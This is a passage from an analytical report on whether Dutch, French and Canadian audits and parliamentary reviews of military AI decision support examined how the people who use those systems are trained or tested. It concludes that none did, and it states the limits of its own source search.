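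The same audit showed that the Algemene Rekenkamer can test how defense personnel behave. It had run eight practical security tests at military sites for its 2022 audit and concluded, among other things, that personnel were not alert enough to security. It recommended raising their awareness and testing security regularly in practice.

In late 2023 the ministry posted a message on its intranet and held workshops. It could not tell whether awareness had improved at all its sites, and only one branch of the armed forces had followed the advice on regular testing. Similarly, a ministry that ran a course on targeting software but never tested the participants would not know whether the course had worked.

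### French parliamentary reports

In October 2024 Anne Le Hénanff, a member of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, devoted the second part of an opinion on the defense budget to military AI. She kept her description of the ministry's AI policy short because of defense secrecy.

Her five recommendations on AI were to strengthen AMIAD, the ministry's new AI agency, clarify who governs AI policy, share more data within the ministry, consider a legal framework, and give French companies large-scale financial support. None concerned user training.

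The EU's AI Act does not cover defense, which may explain the Dutch exclusion. The recommendation on a legal framework addresses the same gap. Le Hénanff warned that people could interpret the omission as either permission or prohibition. She also feared that strict rules would inhibit developers, so she asked only for an open-minded discussion of whether to legislate. If France did pass such a law, it could require user training, and auditors could then check compliance.

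Le Hénanff also lists five kinds of bias that can enter an AI model and affect its output, including badly framed questions, unrepresentative training data and the prejudices of the people who supply the data. The list does not include automation bias. When she presented her work to the defense committee, members asked about drones, secret data, cooperation with allies, and links with companies and universities, but none asked how users would learn to judge the software's output.

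French legislators have since pushed for wider use of AI. In *Amendement n° 450*, Pouzyreff and Vignon (2026) proposed adding a sentence on AI to the update of France's military spending plan, and their colleagues adopted it. Under the amendment, AI is meant to be integrated across all parts of the forces, from collecting data to supporting decisions. The sentence includes nothing about preparing the people who will make those decisions.

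The most detailed French review came from the Senate. Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) held hearings and sent out questionnaires for *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, their report to the Senate's defense committee. They wanted to find out, among other things, how far the forces had adapted to technologies that require new tactics and training. They concluded that France was not ready for a war of robots.

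The three senators treat decision support as a separate category. A group of French and European companies is developing a system called Arcadia, which could offer functions comparable to Maven's. Many French staff officers may therefore soon use such a system.

The senators cite the strike on the school in Minab to show the danger of feeding wrong, incomplete or outdated data into decision-support systems, but they leave open who was responsible. To reduce this danger, they propose collecting and sharing data more systematically. They also want operators to learn to send back data from missions and exercises. This could improve the next version of a model, but an officer who returns all the data correctly could still accept a wrong entry on a target list.

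AMIAD has a unit that evaluates the algorithms used in defense systems. According to Le Gleut and colleagues, the agency looks at the whole system in which an algorithm will work, including how a person can supervise it or take back control. This is the nearest French equivalent to testing user and system together. But the senators describe it as an assessment of risks and safeguards, and they don't mention scoring the people who supervise the algorithm.

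The senators also accept that weapons operators may move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", by which they mean setting the conditions for autonomy in advance. That may require operators to know more, because they would have to foresee the kinds of mistake the system might make instead of reacting to an odd-looking detection when approving each target.

None of the senators' 17 main recommendations calls for training or testing the users of AI decision support. One is to avoid new rules on autonomy that would slow France down technologically, and a compulsory qualification could meet the same objection. The senators give more attention to drone pilots, and say that training and keeping them is a challenge for the forces. Drone piloting is a recognized job, as it is in the United States, so a legislature can more easily notice the training it requires.

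France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes, has also examined AI, but its most detailed study of a single ministry was of a civilian one. *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024) uses the economy and finance ministry as its example and covers 2018 to 2023. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) deals with the national AI strategy, including research and higher education. Stronger university programs may supply the armed forces with engineers, but they don't train serving officers to use particular systems.

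### Canada's review of national security AI

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is examining some of the AI that the Dutch auditors left out. Its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers how departments define, use and govern AI in their national security and intelligence activities. NSIRA opened the review on 27 October 2025 with a letter to ministers, including the defense minister, and sent a copy to the head of the armed forces.

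The agency has a legal right to all information the departments hold, including classified and privileged material, except Cabinet confidences. It can ask for documents, briefings, interviews and access to systems, and may inspect some systems itself. GAO's survey of ten military components, by contrast, relied on what officials reported about their own projects. Reviewers with access to a system could compare its active accounts with training records, or see how often analysts overruled the software.

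They may not do so, however. The letter does not mention training. It says the review aims to establish a baseline that will guide later reviews and reveal gaps, and that baseline could be mainly an inventory. The review also may not cover software that the armed forces use to choose targets in combat. NSIRA listed the review as in progress when it last updated the project's page, on 10 December 2025. It is unclear whether the agency has reported since.

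### Did anyone examine a course, a standard or a test?

Neither of the Dutch audits reports examining a course, a qualification standard or a test for people who use military AI decision support. The French recommendations don't call for any of these, and the Canadian review had produced no public findings by December 2025.

| Review | Military AI in scope | Main evidence | Course, standard or test for users |
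|---|---|---|---|
| Algemene Rekenkamer, government AI | No | Answers from 70 organizations and 11 interviews | No finding |
| Algemene Rekenkamer, border algorithm | Only a border-control algorithm used by military police | Assessment of 55 risks | No finding |
| Assemblée nationale, 2024 | Yes, with limited detail because of secrecy | Hearings | None in the five recommendations on AI |
| Le Gleut and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, including decision support | Hearings and questionnaires | None for decision support in the 17 main recommendations |
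| NSIRA, opened 2025 | AI in national security and intelligence activities | Documents, interviews and possible inspections of systems | No public findings by December 2025 |

The published US and British reviews did little better. The House of Lords and the Dutch audit of API-3 came closest to examining users' training. The Lords asked ministry witnesses about operators' training, but only for autonomous weapons. The Dutch auditors examined a working system in which people check the software's output, and they could have tested those checks as well as the algorithm.

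This null result comes from a search of public, mostly English-language sources, which would miss a classified review or a ministry's internal audit and could miss a public report in another language. Parliaments also keep some reports secret. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, the French Senate's defense committee wrote a report on counter-drone defenses that went only to the president, the prime minister and the armed forces minister.

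Testimony may also contain details that recommendations leave out. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), for example, records a public hearing with AMIAD's director. The comparison does not cover Australia's National Audit Office or public accounts committee, Israel's State Comptroller, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, Canada's Auditor General or the Canadian defense department's internal auditors. Any of them may have examined how users of military AI are trained.
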